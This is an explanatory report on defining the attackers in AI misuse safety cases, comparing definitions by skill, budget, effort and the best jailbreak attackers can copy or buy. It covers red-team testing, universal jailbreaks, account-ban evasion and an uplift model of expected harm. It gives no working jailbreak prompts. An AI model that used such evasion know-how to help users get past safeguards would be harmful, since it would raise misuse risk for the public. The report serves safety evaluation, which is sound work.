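# Defining the attackers in an AI misuse safety case by the best attack they can obtain

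## What a misuse safety case claims and why it must name its attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have been adopting it since about 2024, but the adoption is still incomplete. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI models as they are for aviation or nuclear power is a challenge.

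A misuse safety case has to show that safeguards are good enough against people who want a model's help in doing deliberate harm, such as attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon. Whether they are good enough depends heavily on who these people are and what they can obtain, and there is more than one way to define this.

### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

A safety case makes a single top-level claim, for instance that an AI assistant, with its protections switched on, does not raise the expected harm from biological weapons above a set level. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the author breaks it into smaller and smaller claims until each is narrow enough to assess with a test result or an expert's judgement.

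For an AI assistant, the main claim might break down into three smaller ones: that the model can add to the risk by only one route, that the protections keep the risk on that route below the set level, and that the developer will keep the protections running for as long as people can use the model. To support the second claim, the developer must show that the test requests resemble those a real attacker would make, that the tested protections match those in the released product, and that the testers were at least as good at breaking in as the attackers will be. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this structure. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and for the claim about the testers it includes how the developer hired them and what it paid them for a successful break.

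The testers stand in for the attackers, so nobody can judge whether the testers were good enough without some description of the attackers.

A safety case can easily omit the description of its attackers. Feakins and colleagues criticize one AI safety case, about cyberattacks, for attaching evidence directly to a claim without any reasoning to connect them. In a misuse case, the missing reasoning is often about attackers. A developer's red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses) tries and fails to get dangerous help from the model, and the developer concludes that outsiders will fail too. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this inference naive because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer did. They propose giving the red team an advantage, such as full knowledge of the protections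 or a weakened version of them. That seems sensible, but how large the advantage must be still depends on the attacker.

A developer can avoid much of this by showing that its model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm. Shah and colleagues call this an inability case, and it rests on tests of what the model can do with no protections in place. This option is becoming unavailable for the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The safety case for such a model has to rest on its protections.

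### Accidents and attackers

Engineers developed the safety case mainly with accidents in mind, such as a bird hitting an engine, a pipe corroding, or an operator misreading a dial. Unlike the causes of these accidents, attackers look for the weakest target and pass their methods on to other attackers.

Schneier's 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* contrasts "Murphy's computer", where a program has to survive only random errors, with "Satan's computer", where it has to survive a hostile opponent. The second term comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which examines cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers on a network establish who is who. Such a protocol may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after publication, because an opponent can alter the messages at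 will.

A filter's average failure rate understates the risk when attackers can search for wordings that get through. Suppose a filter stops 999 out of every 1,000 ways of wording a forbidden request. If bad requests arrived at random, as faults do, one in a thousand would get through, and an engineer might accept that. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. A clever attacker will need fewer tries. Once someone posts a wording that works, the next person's chance of succeeding on the first try is close to 100%, even though the filter still fails on only one wording in a thousand.

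Attackers can also choose which model to target. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that people stopped by one model's protections could look for another model that will help them.

The argument also stays valid for less time when there is an attacker, because a misuse safety case can fail even if the model hasn't changed. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) explain in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* that safety engineers expect a safety case to stay valid after certification unless the system or its use changes in a major way, whereas a security argument has to cope with faster change, such as the discovery of a new vulnerability. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, warns in its summary *Making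 safeguard evaluations actionable* that after a model's release more people will try to evade its protections and new methods of doing so will emerge.

A safety case should be transparent so that a regulator can check it, but *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) notes that the same transparency shows attackers the system's weaknesses. This risk would not arise if accidents were the only worry. Partly for reasons like this, safety cases and security cases developed separately. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case while neglecting much of the method, especially its attention to decisions made long before release. Their complaint seems fair, but a developer who took more care during development would still have to work out which attackers to prepare for.

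### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a model. Some safeguards act on the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests or running classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. Others control who has access to the model, for example by banning accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

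Suppose a newspaper runs a prize crossword and gives its readers an AI assistant that has the week's solution on file. The newspaper has trained the assistant to decline requests for answers, added a classifier that scans every reply for words from the grid, and warned readers that it will suspend anyone who keeps asking. A reader who finds a phrasing that gets the answer to 14 across has found a jailbreak. If the same phrasing works for nearly every clue with only the number changed, the jailbreak is universal.

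Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because a serious harmful project needs many answers and a one-off failure of the safeguards gives only one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher whose team looks for universal jailbreaks compares one to a recipe that a person can reuse to get accurate harmful information. The number of requests it has to work on is a matter of convention. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons. Clymer and colleagues ask for more. The jailbreak must be automatic or trivial to carry out, and the answers must be the same as unrestricted access would give. A jailbreak can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so counts from different studies can't be compared directly.

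Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm compared with what they could do without the model. Say a weak solver finishes the prize crossword one week in ten unaided, and would finish it nine weeks in ten with the assistant's full help. That solver's uplift is 80 percentage points. A champion who already finishes 95% of the time can gain at most five points, so the same safeguards matter far more for the weak solver than for the champion.

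Something similar probably holds for weapons, at least while models know roughly what experts know. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that sophisticated attackers may be less of a concern for AI systems that do not greatly exceed human abilities. This is one reason to build a misuse case around novices, as Clymer and colleagues do. The reasoning weakens as models improve, because a model that surpasses experts can help them too.

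### Robust against whom

The claim that a model's safeguards are robust is incomplete until it names the attackers they are robust against. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 jailbreaks, put together mostly from public techniques, against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. Yet according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak did get help with cyberattacks from the same model. The two results are compatible because Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and deliberately left out methods that search against the live model. They say themselves that passing their test does not guarantee security. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore appears robust against someone limited to those attacks, but it was not robust against whoever found the other jailbreak.

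A misuse safety case needs an adversary class, the set of attackers its author claims the safeguards can withstand. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state which threat actors a safeguard requirement covers and what that requirement assumes. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says the assumptions behind a cyber threat model should cover the tools, skills and resources an attack takes, and actors ranging from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups. These groups are skilled, patient teams that often work for states.

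The choice of attacker class can determine whether a safety case succeeds. A developer could define its attackers as people who ask once, in plain words, and give up when the model refuses. Nearly any safeguard would withstand them, so the safety case would be true, but it would be useless because the class leaves out the people who might cause a catastrophe. A developer that instead claimed to withstand every attacker could not gather the evidence to support that claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state, whose full abilities are classified. A workable class has to include the people who could plausibly do the harm and exclude those whom no available tester can imitate.

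Defining the attackers as "people with no technical expertise" becomes a problem when one of them finds a tool that someone else has made. The class otherwise seems suitable, since it includes a very large number of people and a developer can easily hire testers who are more skilled than they are.

### The copied jailbreak

The weak crossword solver from earlier wants the prize, and she spends four evenings trying to talk the assistant into giving her the answers. It refuses every time. On the fifth evening she finds a jailbreak on a forum, pastes it in, and has the whole grid within ten minutes.

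She is no better at crosswords or at fooling AI systems than she was the night before, and no richer, but her chance of finishing the grid has risen from one in ten to about nine in ten. If the newspaper had claimed that its assistant withstands casual solvers, the claim would have been true for four evenings and then false, because a better attack had come within her reach even though neither she nor the assistant had changed.

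FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a rough counterpart involving a real model. It used three attacks, including a jailbreak that was already public, and none required complex implementation or advanced knowledge of machine learning. Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across every domain. Professionals ran the attacks, so the result is better evidence of how little skill the attacks require than of how well a beginner would do with them.

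The proposal in this report responds to cases like the solver's. It defines an adversary class by the strongest attack its members can copy for free or buy within a stated budget on a stated date. The developer must then show that the safeguards keep risk acceptably low against that attack, regardless of who invented it or how little its user understands.

A safety case can instead define attackers by their skill, from novice to expert, by their resources (money, equipment and staff), or by the effort, in hours or dollars, that a person must spend to get past the safeguards. The solver's skill and resources stayed the same all week, so defining attackers by either would miss the change. A definition based on effort would capture it, but only if someone measured the effort again after the post appeared.

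No single paper sets out the whole proposal. Clymer and colleagues raise the central worry, that people with no harmful aims may find and share jailbreaks that novices then use. They would also let a red team search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web with a novice's means, although they still define the novice by experience and a budget of under $30,000. Timm and colleagues show one way to test against publicly available jailbreaks, using techniques from published papers, code repositories and forums, but they aim to set a minimum standard for safeguards and do not define a class of attackers by what is publicly available. The question of how severe a newly found jailbreak is comes from a draft framework that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anthropic said it published it because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe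 a jailbreak's severity to each other.

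## Defining attackers by skill or by resources

Most published definitions of attackers describe people by what they know, how much money they have, and how many of them work together. Clymer and colleagues give one of the most explicit definitions for misuse. Their example safety case covers a "novice actor", or "lone wolf", who has little or no experience in the field of the intended harm and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt at misuse counts only if the novice puts more than two weeks into it.

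Two claims in the safety case depend on this definition. The first is that the model can add to the risk only by helping novices, so the rest of the argument leaves out experts, organised groups and states. The second is that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices, have comparable resources and have good reasons to try hard. The budget also sets the price below which the developer buys up jailbreaks on black markets.

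### The attackers Anthropic names

Anthropic allows for a somewhat more educated attacker. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defends the protections for models that may have crossed a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly assist people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic gave undergraduate STEM degrees as an example. A biology graduate could therefore belong to Anthropic's class of attackers but probably not to that of Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic's class also includes groups and has no fixed budget. The company has to show only that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.

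After describing the attackers by their education, Anthropic divides the threat by how they get the help. An attacker might:

- use a universal jailbreak that an ordinary internet search turns up;
- discover one alone;
- get a private one from someone else, perhaps on a black market;
- exploit an account that Anthropic has exempted from some safeguards;
- steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities;
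- use a stolen copy that someone else has spread;
- piece the help together from harmless-looking questions.

The same science graduate could take any of these routes. Anthropic considers the first route the most important, so even in this report much of the argument is about which attacks are available.

The company's policy has since expanded to cover stronger attackers. According to Anthropic's public change log (2026), version 2.1, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.3, effective that May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also includes a goal, set in February, of preparing for attackers too sophisticated for the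 company's existing tests to imitate, such as state-sponsored groups with large teams working to get past its safeguards.

Experts can be a concern well before states are. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A safety case limited to novices would have left these users out, though one episode can't show how common they are, and "could support" doesn't establish what they intended.

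### What official bodies ask for

The UK's AI Security Institute leaves the choice of attacker to the developer. The summary of its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards shows how to rewrite a usage policy as a requirement. In its example, a policy that "users are not allowed" to carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that "safeguards must prevent users" from doing so. The institute advises developers to name the threat actors as well, because otherwise the requirement covers every user, from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service.

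According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is much more specific about people who steal models than about people who misuse them. Companies that sign must state which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, starting with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

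There is no equivalent definition for misuse. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. When companies test a model, they must be at least as good as the relevant misuse actors at drawing out what it can do. This requirement depends on what attackers can achieve against a model, regardless of their education or money. But the relevant actors are the ones in the company's own risk scenarios, so the company still largely decides who its attackers are.

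### RAND's operational capacity levels

The Code's definition of outside thieves closely follows the third level of a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND created the scale for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent the theft of frontier model weights. The scale is the fullest resource-based description of attackers in use in AI security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions and applied them to the theft of research know-how. The five levels, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC), are as follows.

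| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
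| OC4: routine operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, with state support |

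The levels describe operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. A capable team of hackers counts as OC2 when it runs a low-priority attack. Each level includes everything that the levels below it can do. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies how attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure. It uses one anyway because companies and governments need a shared way to match more dangerous models with stronger security.

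RAND used the scale to decide how much security a developer needs. With the help of experts, it rated how feasible 38 methods of stealing weights were at each level, then assembled defences to match. RAND explicitly excluded misuse through a model's normal interface, so a developer who borrows its levels for a misuse safety case is using them for something they were not designed to do. The AI Security Institute's principles cover misuse but exclude theft.

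The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example does not fit any OC level. The novice has just under $30,000, almost three times the budget of an OC2 operation, but may have less skill than OC1, which assumes some professional knowledge of information security. A single scale works reasonably well for groups that break into companies, because their money, staff and skill tend to rise together. There is less reason to expect that of people who might misuse a chatbot.

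### Why describe the people at all

One advantage of these definitions is that they match the information governments and researchers already have about dangerous groups. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for them in 2020. An analyst can use figures like these to place a known group on the scale, at least roughly. Finding out which jailbreaks the group has would usually be much harder. RAND's experts also agreed more about what attackers at the three lower levels could do than about what those at the top two could do, and most of the people a misuse case has to consider probably belong at the lower levels.

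The definitions also stay the same over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could reuse the 2024 wording two years later, and a regulator can more easily compare two safety cases written a year apart if both concern the same attackers. The attackers' abilities can still change. RAND's levels describe who is attacking, while a separate set of scores estimates what they can do at present. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially, and that new infrastructure could make existing attacks more accessible. A safety case that keeps the definitions but never updates the scores loses the benefit of separating them.

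The third advantage is that defining attackers by skill or resources also covers what happens after a jailbreak. A person who wants to build a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, carry out laboratory work and notice when something has gone wrong, and money and training affect the chance of success at every stage. Anthropic expects the most worrying projects to take weeks or months, and non-experts to need answers to dozens of questions. Clymer and colleagues estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, as part of their "uplift model", a calculation of how much an AI assistant adds to the risk.

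### Two different skills

The word "skill" covers both the ability to get past a model's safeguards and the ability to do harm with the answers, and an attacker may have one without the other. An experienced virologist might give up after the first refusal, and a hobbyist who can get past every filter might not know what to ask.

Clymer and colleagues define their novice by experience in the field of harm, but the red team's main task is getting past the safeguards. Someone who has spent three years finding jailbreaks for fun but has never studied biology would be a novice in a biological weapons case, yet might be better at jailbreaking than the developer's testers. Anthropic's criterion of "basic STEM backgrounds" also doesn't account for jailbreaking skill. The problem is smaller in cybersecurity, where knowing how to attack software may help with attacking a model's safeguards.

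Skill at jailbreaking is also very unevenly spread. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 participants who got past the safeguards on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. This is good evidence that an ordinary novice working alone would fail against classifiers like these, but weaker evidence that novices as a group would fail, because any one of those four could publish a method for everyone else.

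A developer could try to fix the definition by requiring that a novice have no experience in either biology or jailbreaking. That would exclude the hobbyist, but someone who copies the hobbyist's method would still count as a novice, because they have neither skill.

Ordinary computer security has long had this problem. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give its user full remote control of a device. The buyer doesn't have to know how to build one, and $180 is well within the OC1 budget. Similarly, an attacker can use a shared jailbreak to get past safeguards without having learned how, although evidence is needed to show how much this helps attackers in practice. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks of its protected models to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If so, a person with a basic science background faces a serious obstacle on most days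 and a much smaller one on the rest, even though their education and skill haven't changed.

### What a budget can buy

Defining attackers by budget has a similar weakness, because what a budget can buy depends on prices. If a universal jailbreak costs $50,000 in January and $20,000 in June, a novice with $29,000 can afford it only in June. The safety case would describe this attacker the same way in both months, but by June one of its important claims may have become false.

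One reason to expect prices to fall is that whoever finds a jailbreak does the work once and can then sell copies to many buyers, each paying a fraction of what the work cost. RAND makes a related point about states and other advanced attackers. An exploit might cost $500,000 to develop or buy, but an organisation that already has the tools pays much less for one more attack. Estimating the cost from scratch therefore overstates what such an attacker pays. The same should be true of anyone who can use a tool that someone else paid to develop.

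A single budget figure also doesn't show how the attacker divides the money. In May 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 to people who reported universal jailbreaks for these weapons. A novice with $29,000 could outbid the company for one but would have only about $3,000 left for equipment and materials, while a novice who found the same jailbreak free on a forum would still have the full $29,000. Both have a budget of "under $30,000", but their prospects in the laboratory are very different. The reward is not a market price, and the closeness of the $26,000 and $29,000 figures means little.

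Headcounts may become as unreliable as budgets for ranking attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system for finding jailbreaks, probably with heavy automation, that would at least match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its rewards programme. It marked the goal as completed in October, after comparing the system with rewards programmes it had run between April and September. Anthropic was attacking its own classifiers for biological weapons, and outsiders may have no similar system. If they did, one person might be able to do jailbreaking work that previously required a large group, and a scale based on headcount would rank that person far too low.

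### What resources still limit

A defender of skill and resource definitions can accept all this and reply that an attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to carry out the attack. A jailbreak can supply instructions, but not a laboratory, manual skill or several free months. A novice's ability to get instructions matters less if the novice would almost certainly fail with them.

Anthropic's public challenge gives this reply some support. A grader told participants whether their answers contained the necessary details, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A real novice would have no grader and might not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. The jailbroken answers also contained less of the expected detail than unrestricted ones on seven of the eight questions. As Anthropic points out, though, participants probably stopped improving an answer once it was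 good enough to pass, which weakens this second piece of evidence.

The defender is right that the risk can be acceptable even when the safeguards fail, if attackers who get the model's help are still unlikely enough to cause harm. Let *e* be the chance that an attacker gets enough help past the safeguards, and *h* the chance that the attacker then causes harm. Ignoring what the attacker could do without the model, the risk from one attempt is *e* × *h*. If *e* is 2% and *h* is 5%, the risk is 0.1%. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works every time, *e* rises to 100% and the risk becomes 5%, fifty times as high, although nobody has gained any money or laboratory skill. But if *h* were only 0.1%, the risk after publication would be 0.1%.

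An attacker's skill in the field of harm and most of their resources belong in the estimate of *h*, but they are a poor guide to *e* once people share their methods. A developer could still describe the person doing the laboratory work as a novice with little experience and less than $30,000, and use something else to describe that person's ability to get past the safeguards.

How reassuring a low *h* is also depends on the kind of harm. In biology, much of the work remains physical. In cybersecurity, a model like OpenAI's Astra may be able to do a large part of the work, so an attacker's own skill and staff are a weaker guide to either number.

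## Defining attackers by the effort a break takes

A developer can also measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards and define the adversary class as everyone who would give up before finishing that work, whatever their education or budget. The safety case then has to show that few enough people would carry on for the risk to stay acceptable.

Defining attackers by effort is attractive because a developer can measure effort by timing testers as they try to misuse the model, whereas it can't interview the people who might one day misuse it. The AI Security Institute, which helped write the example safety case described earlier, sees this as a way to connect tests with decisions. If a developer can measure how well its safeguards work, it can set a threshold in advance and make its release decisions openly. Clymer and colleagues describe their attacker as a novice, but most of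 their argument is about how much time a novice would need and how much they would be willing to spend.

### Timing the testers

The measurement starts with a set of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write requests for every stage of the harmful project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to testers, the developer can replace them with milder ones, but it has to justify the swap, for instance by showing that it trained its safeguards just as thoroughly on the milder requests as on the real ones.

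The developer then pays people to get the requests answered. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and also running a public bounty programme. The developer pays the contractors a flat wage plus a performance bonus, and pays the bounty hunters only for results. It drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, and avoids hiring anyone with shares in the company, because they would gain if the test found nothing.

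Testers can word a request however they like, split it into pieces, and take the requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards), and a tester whose answer falls short can try again. Real attackers would have no grader and would need the answers in the order their project requires. Clymer and colleagues considered a more realistic test that heavily penalises wrong submissions, but chose the easier one because its errors overstate the risk, a kind of choice they call conservative.

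One adjustment deals with universal jailbreaks. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before any retraining, whereas a real attacker might need only a few answers a day. So during the test the developer retrains after every three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. This is reasonable if attackers ask for help a little at a time. But an attacker who expects the jailbreak to stop working tomorrow has good reason to ask everything today, although some questions will depend on laboratory results that don't exist yet.

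The test produces one curve for each tester, which Clymer and colleagues call a safeguard evasion cost curve. It shows how many answers the tester had obtained after each hour of trying. In an invented example, Ana needs a new trick for every request and spends ten hours on each, so thirty answers take her 300 hours. Ben gets no answers for 200 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and collects all thirty in the next hour, for a total of 201 hours.

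The two totals are fairly close, but the methods would save very different amounts of work for a third person who copied them. Ana can pass on thirty tricks, each of which works for one question. Anyone who copies Ben's method can skip the 200 hours and start at the last hour.

### Adding the cost of bans

An attacker who keeps making suspicious requests will lose accounts, and replacing them takes time. If the developer actually banned its testers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results would vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the time spent finding jailbreaks separately from the time spent replacing accounts. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To find out how large the penalty should be, a second team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts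 estimate the effort required for any methods that would be illegal for the team to try.

If a tester took 90 hours to get thirty answers and would have lost four accounts on the way, and a new account takes 15 hours to obtain, the developer records 150 hours. (These numbers are invented too.)

The developer then combines the adjusted curves and extends them beyond the range it tested. The result is *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. It has a spread of possible values because some testers are faster than others.

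### From hours to expected harm

A figure such as 150 hours doesn't show whether a model is safe. For that, the developer needs to know how many attackers would put in the 150 hours and what they would achieve. Clymer and colleagues answer this with their uplift model, which calculates the expected harm per year as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *R* is the expected harm in a year.
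- *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year.
- *D* is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- *t* is the time an attacker puts into an attempt.
- *f*(*t*) is the probability density of that time, which describes how common attackers of each degree of persistence are.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time *t*.

For each value of *t* from zero upwards, the integral multiplies the chance of success at that level of persistence by how common that level is. It adds the results to give the average chance of success per attempt.

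The developer does this calculation with different versions of *p*(*t*): p_none for when there is no AI assistant, p_pre for when attackers have an assistant without safeguards, and p_post for when the safeguards are on. The uplift from the released assistant is the risk calculated with p_post minus the risk calculated with p_none.

Experts on the threat estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and p_none, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre. The red team's hours come in through p_post:

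p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

*Q* is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per week with an unguarded assistant, so making *r* requests takes *r*/*Q* weeks. The equation means that an attacker facing safeguards makes the same progress as one using an unguarded assistant, but *E*(*r*) weeks later. If an attacker would have a 40% chance of success after 30 weeks with the unguarded assistant, and evasion takes 20 weeks, they have that chance after 50 weeks instead.

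The published paper's equation for the risk without an AI assistant uses p_pre, which must be a misprint, because the paper defines p_none for that case. Using p_pre would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unguarded one, and the uplift would be negative for any safeguards that worked at all. The calculation below uses p_none.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some harmful project, and the time they are willing to work on it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks. Most give up early, and the share who would continue for at least *t* weeks is e^(−t/10). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an attempt always succeeds if the person works long enough and fails otherwise. The integral is then the share of people willing to work that long.

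The project takes 60 weeks without AI and 30 weeks with an unguarded model, to which the attacker sends two requests a week, or 60 in total. The red team finds that evading the safeguards for all 60 requests adds 20 weeks, so the project takes 50 weeks with safeguards on.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who last that long | Expected successes a year | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 60 | 0.25% | 0.25 | none |
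| Assistant with safeguards | 50 | 0.67% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 4.98% | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The safeguards remove about 91% of the added risk here, because few people will spend 50 weeks on the project. The safeguards don't make the project impossible for anyone, so a developer that looked only at whether its testers eventually got through would have missed this reduction.

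If someone publishes a universal jailbreak and evasion time drops to almost nothing, the project takes about 30 weeks again, and the added risk rises about elevenfold, from 0.43 to 4.7 successes a year.

The results also depend heavily on how patient the attackers are, which no red team can measure. If their mean patience were 30 weeks instead of 10, the same safeguards would leave an added risk of about 5.4 successes a year, more than twelve times as high, even though the testers' hours hadn't changed. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. They still think it is generally better than no model, which seems right as long as the developer publishes the range of answers and not just one.

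### What the model assumes about the attackers

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Several are simplifications that probably do little harm, such as assuming that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded model, and that an attempt lasting less than two weeks never succeeds. The assumption that the AI affects the risk only by changing how much time a project takes is harder to accept for a model that can do things its user could not do in any amount of time, but the developer could represent this by setting p_none close to zero.

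The assumption that attempts are independent matters more when jailbreaks are shared. The expected number of successes is the sum of everyone's individual chances, whether or not those chances are linked. But the developer will get those chances wrong by estimating them from testers who each started from nothing. In the invented example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a universal jailbreak is public all year. The expected number of successes is then 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 5.0, or about 1.1, and the added risk is twice the estimate based on the red team's hours. The harm would also be concentrated in the years when a universal jailbreak is public.

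Another assumption is that the number of attempts per year, *a*, stays fixed. If news of an easy jailbreak attracted people who would otherwise not have tried, *a* would rise as *E*(*r*) fell, and the elevenfold increase would be an underestimate.

Clymer and colleagues allow for a sudden break by simulating the appearance of a universal jailbreak and checking that a one-month grace period for responding is short enough. After release, their red team also keeps looking for jailbreaks found by other people. If it finds one, the team's next curve will show that evasion now takes little effort.

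### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

People who certify ordinary IT products were scoring attacks by effort long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model. Under the Common Criteria (2022), the international scheme for certifying IT security, an evaluator who finds a way to break a product calculates its "attack potential" by adding up points for five factors:

- elapsed time, from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months;
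- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several fields;
- knowledge of the product, from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets;
- window of opportunity, meaning access to the product, from 0 for unlimited to 10 for difficult;
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of specially made ones.

An attack that scores 9 points or fewer needs only "Basic" attack potential. The grades above it are "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High". A certificate names the grade of attacker the product can resist. Points measure effort more fully than hours do, because an attacker can often save time by bringing in an expert or buying a better tool. The points are rough, and the scheme's manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies.

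The points system doesn't score an attacker's motivation. The Common Criteria manual says motivation is relevant to which attackers a product should resist, but warns that it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from it except at the extremes. The uplift model requires such an estimate, *f*(*t*), which is its weakest input. A points system avoids the need for this estimate, but it can't show how much harm to expect.

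For some attacks, a single measure of effort works well however many people know the method. The Common Criteria manual gives the example of a terminal that users unlock with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and simple runs such as 7654 are not allowed. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without triggering the lock and will need about 42 hours on average. Even if everyone knows this method, guessing the next user's number will still take about 42 hours on average.

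A universal jailbreak is different because most of the time goes into finding the method and very little into using it. The general scoring table doesn't separate the two, since it counts elapsed time as the total for finding a weakness, developing an attack and carrying it out. According to the manual, however, information and sophisticated tools on the internet can substantially increase an attacker's abilities, and people sometimes create and give away tools that take little expertise to use.

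### Scoring finding and repeating separately

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has evaluators assign separate points to two stages of an attack. "Identification" means creating the attack and showing that it works, and "exploitation" means repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different person repeats the attack, following a step-by-step script from the first attacker, such as one published on the internet.

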